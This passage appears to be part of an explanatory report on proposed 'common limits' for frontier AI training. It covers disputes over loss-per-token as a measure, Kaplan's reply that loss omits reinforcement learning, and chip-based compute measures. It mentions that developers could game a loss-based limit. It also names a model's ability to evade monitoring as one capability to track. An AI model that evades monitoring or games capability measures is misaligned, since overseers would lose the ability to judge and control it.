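Davidmanheim (2026) objected to the unit the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, so the second model looks much closer to a limit. OpenAI employees replied that the difference in tokens was easy to adjust for and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

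Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal ability scale, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore stop the weaker model first. TPP has a similar fault when it rates the Ascend 910C above the newer 950.

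Kaplan also said that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good, giving up almost nothing to do so. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate gaming would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Kaplan proposes tracking several more things, including a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would close some gaps but give companies more measurements to dispute, as a ceiling on memory bandwidth would for chips.

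Chips are easier to measure than models in one respect, because a rival that has a chip can test its peak speed without relying on its maker. But a chip's weight doesn't measure the capability of the models trained on it. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Even so, Kaplan thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI development.
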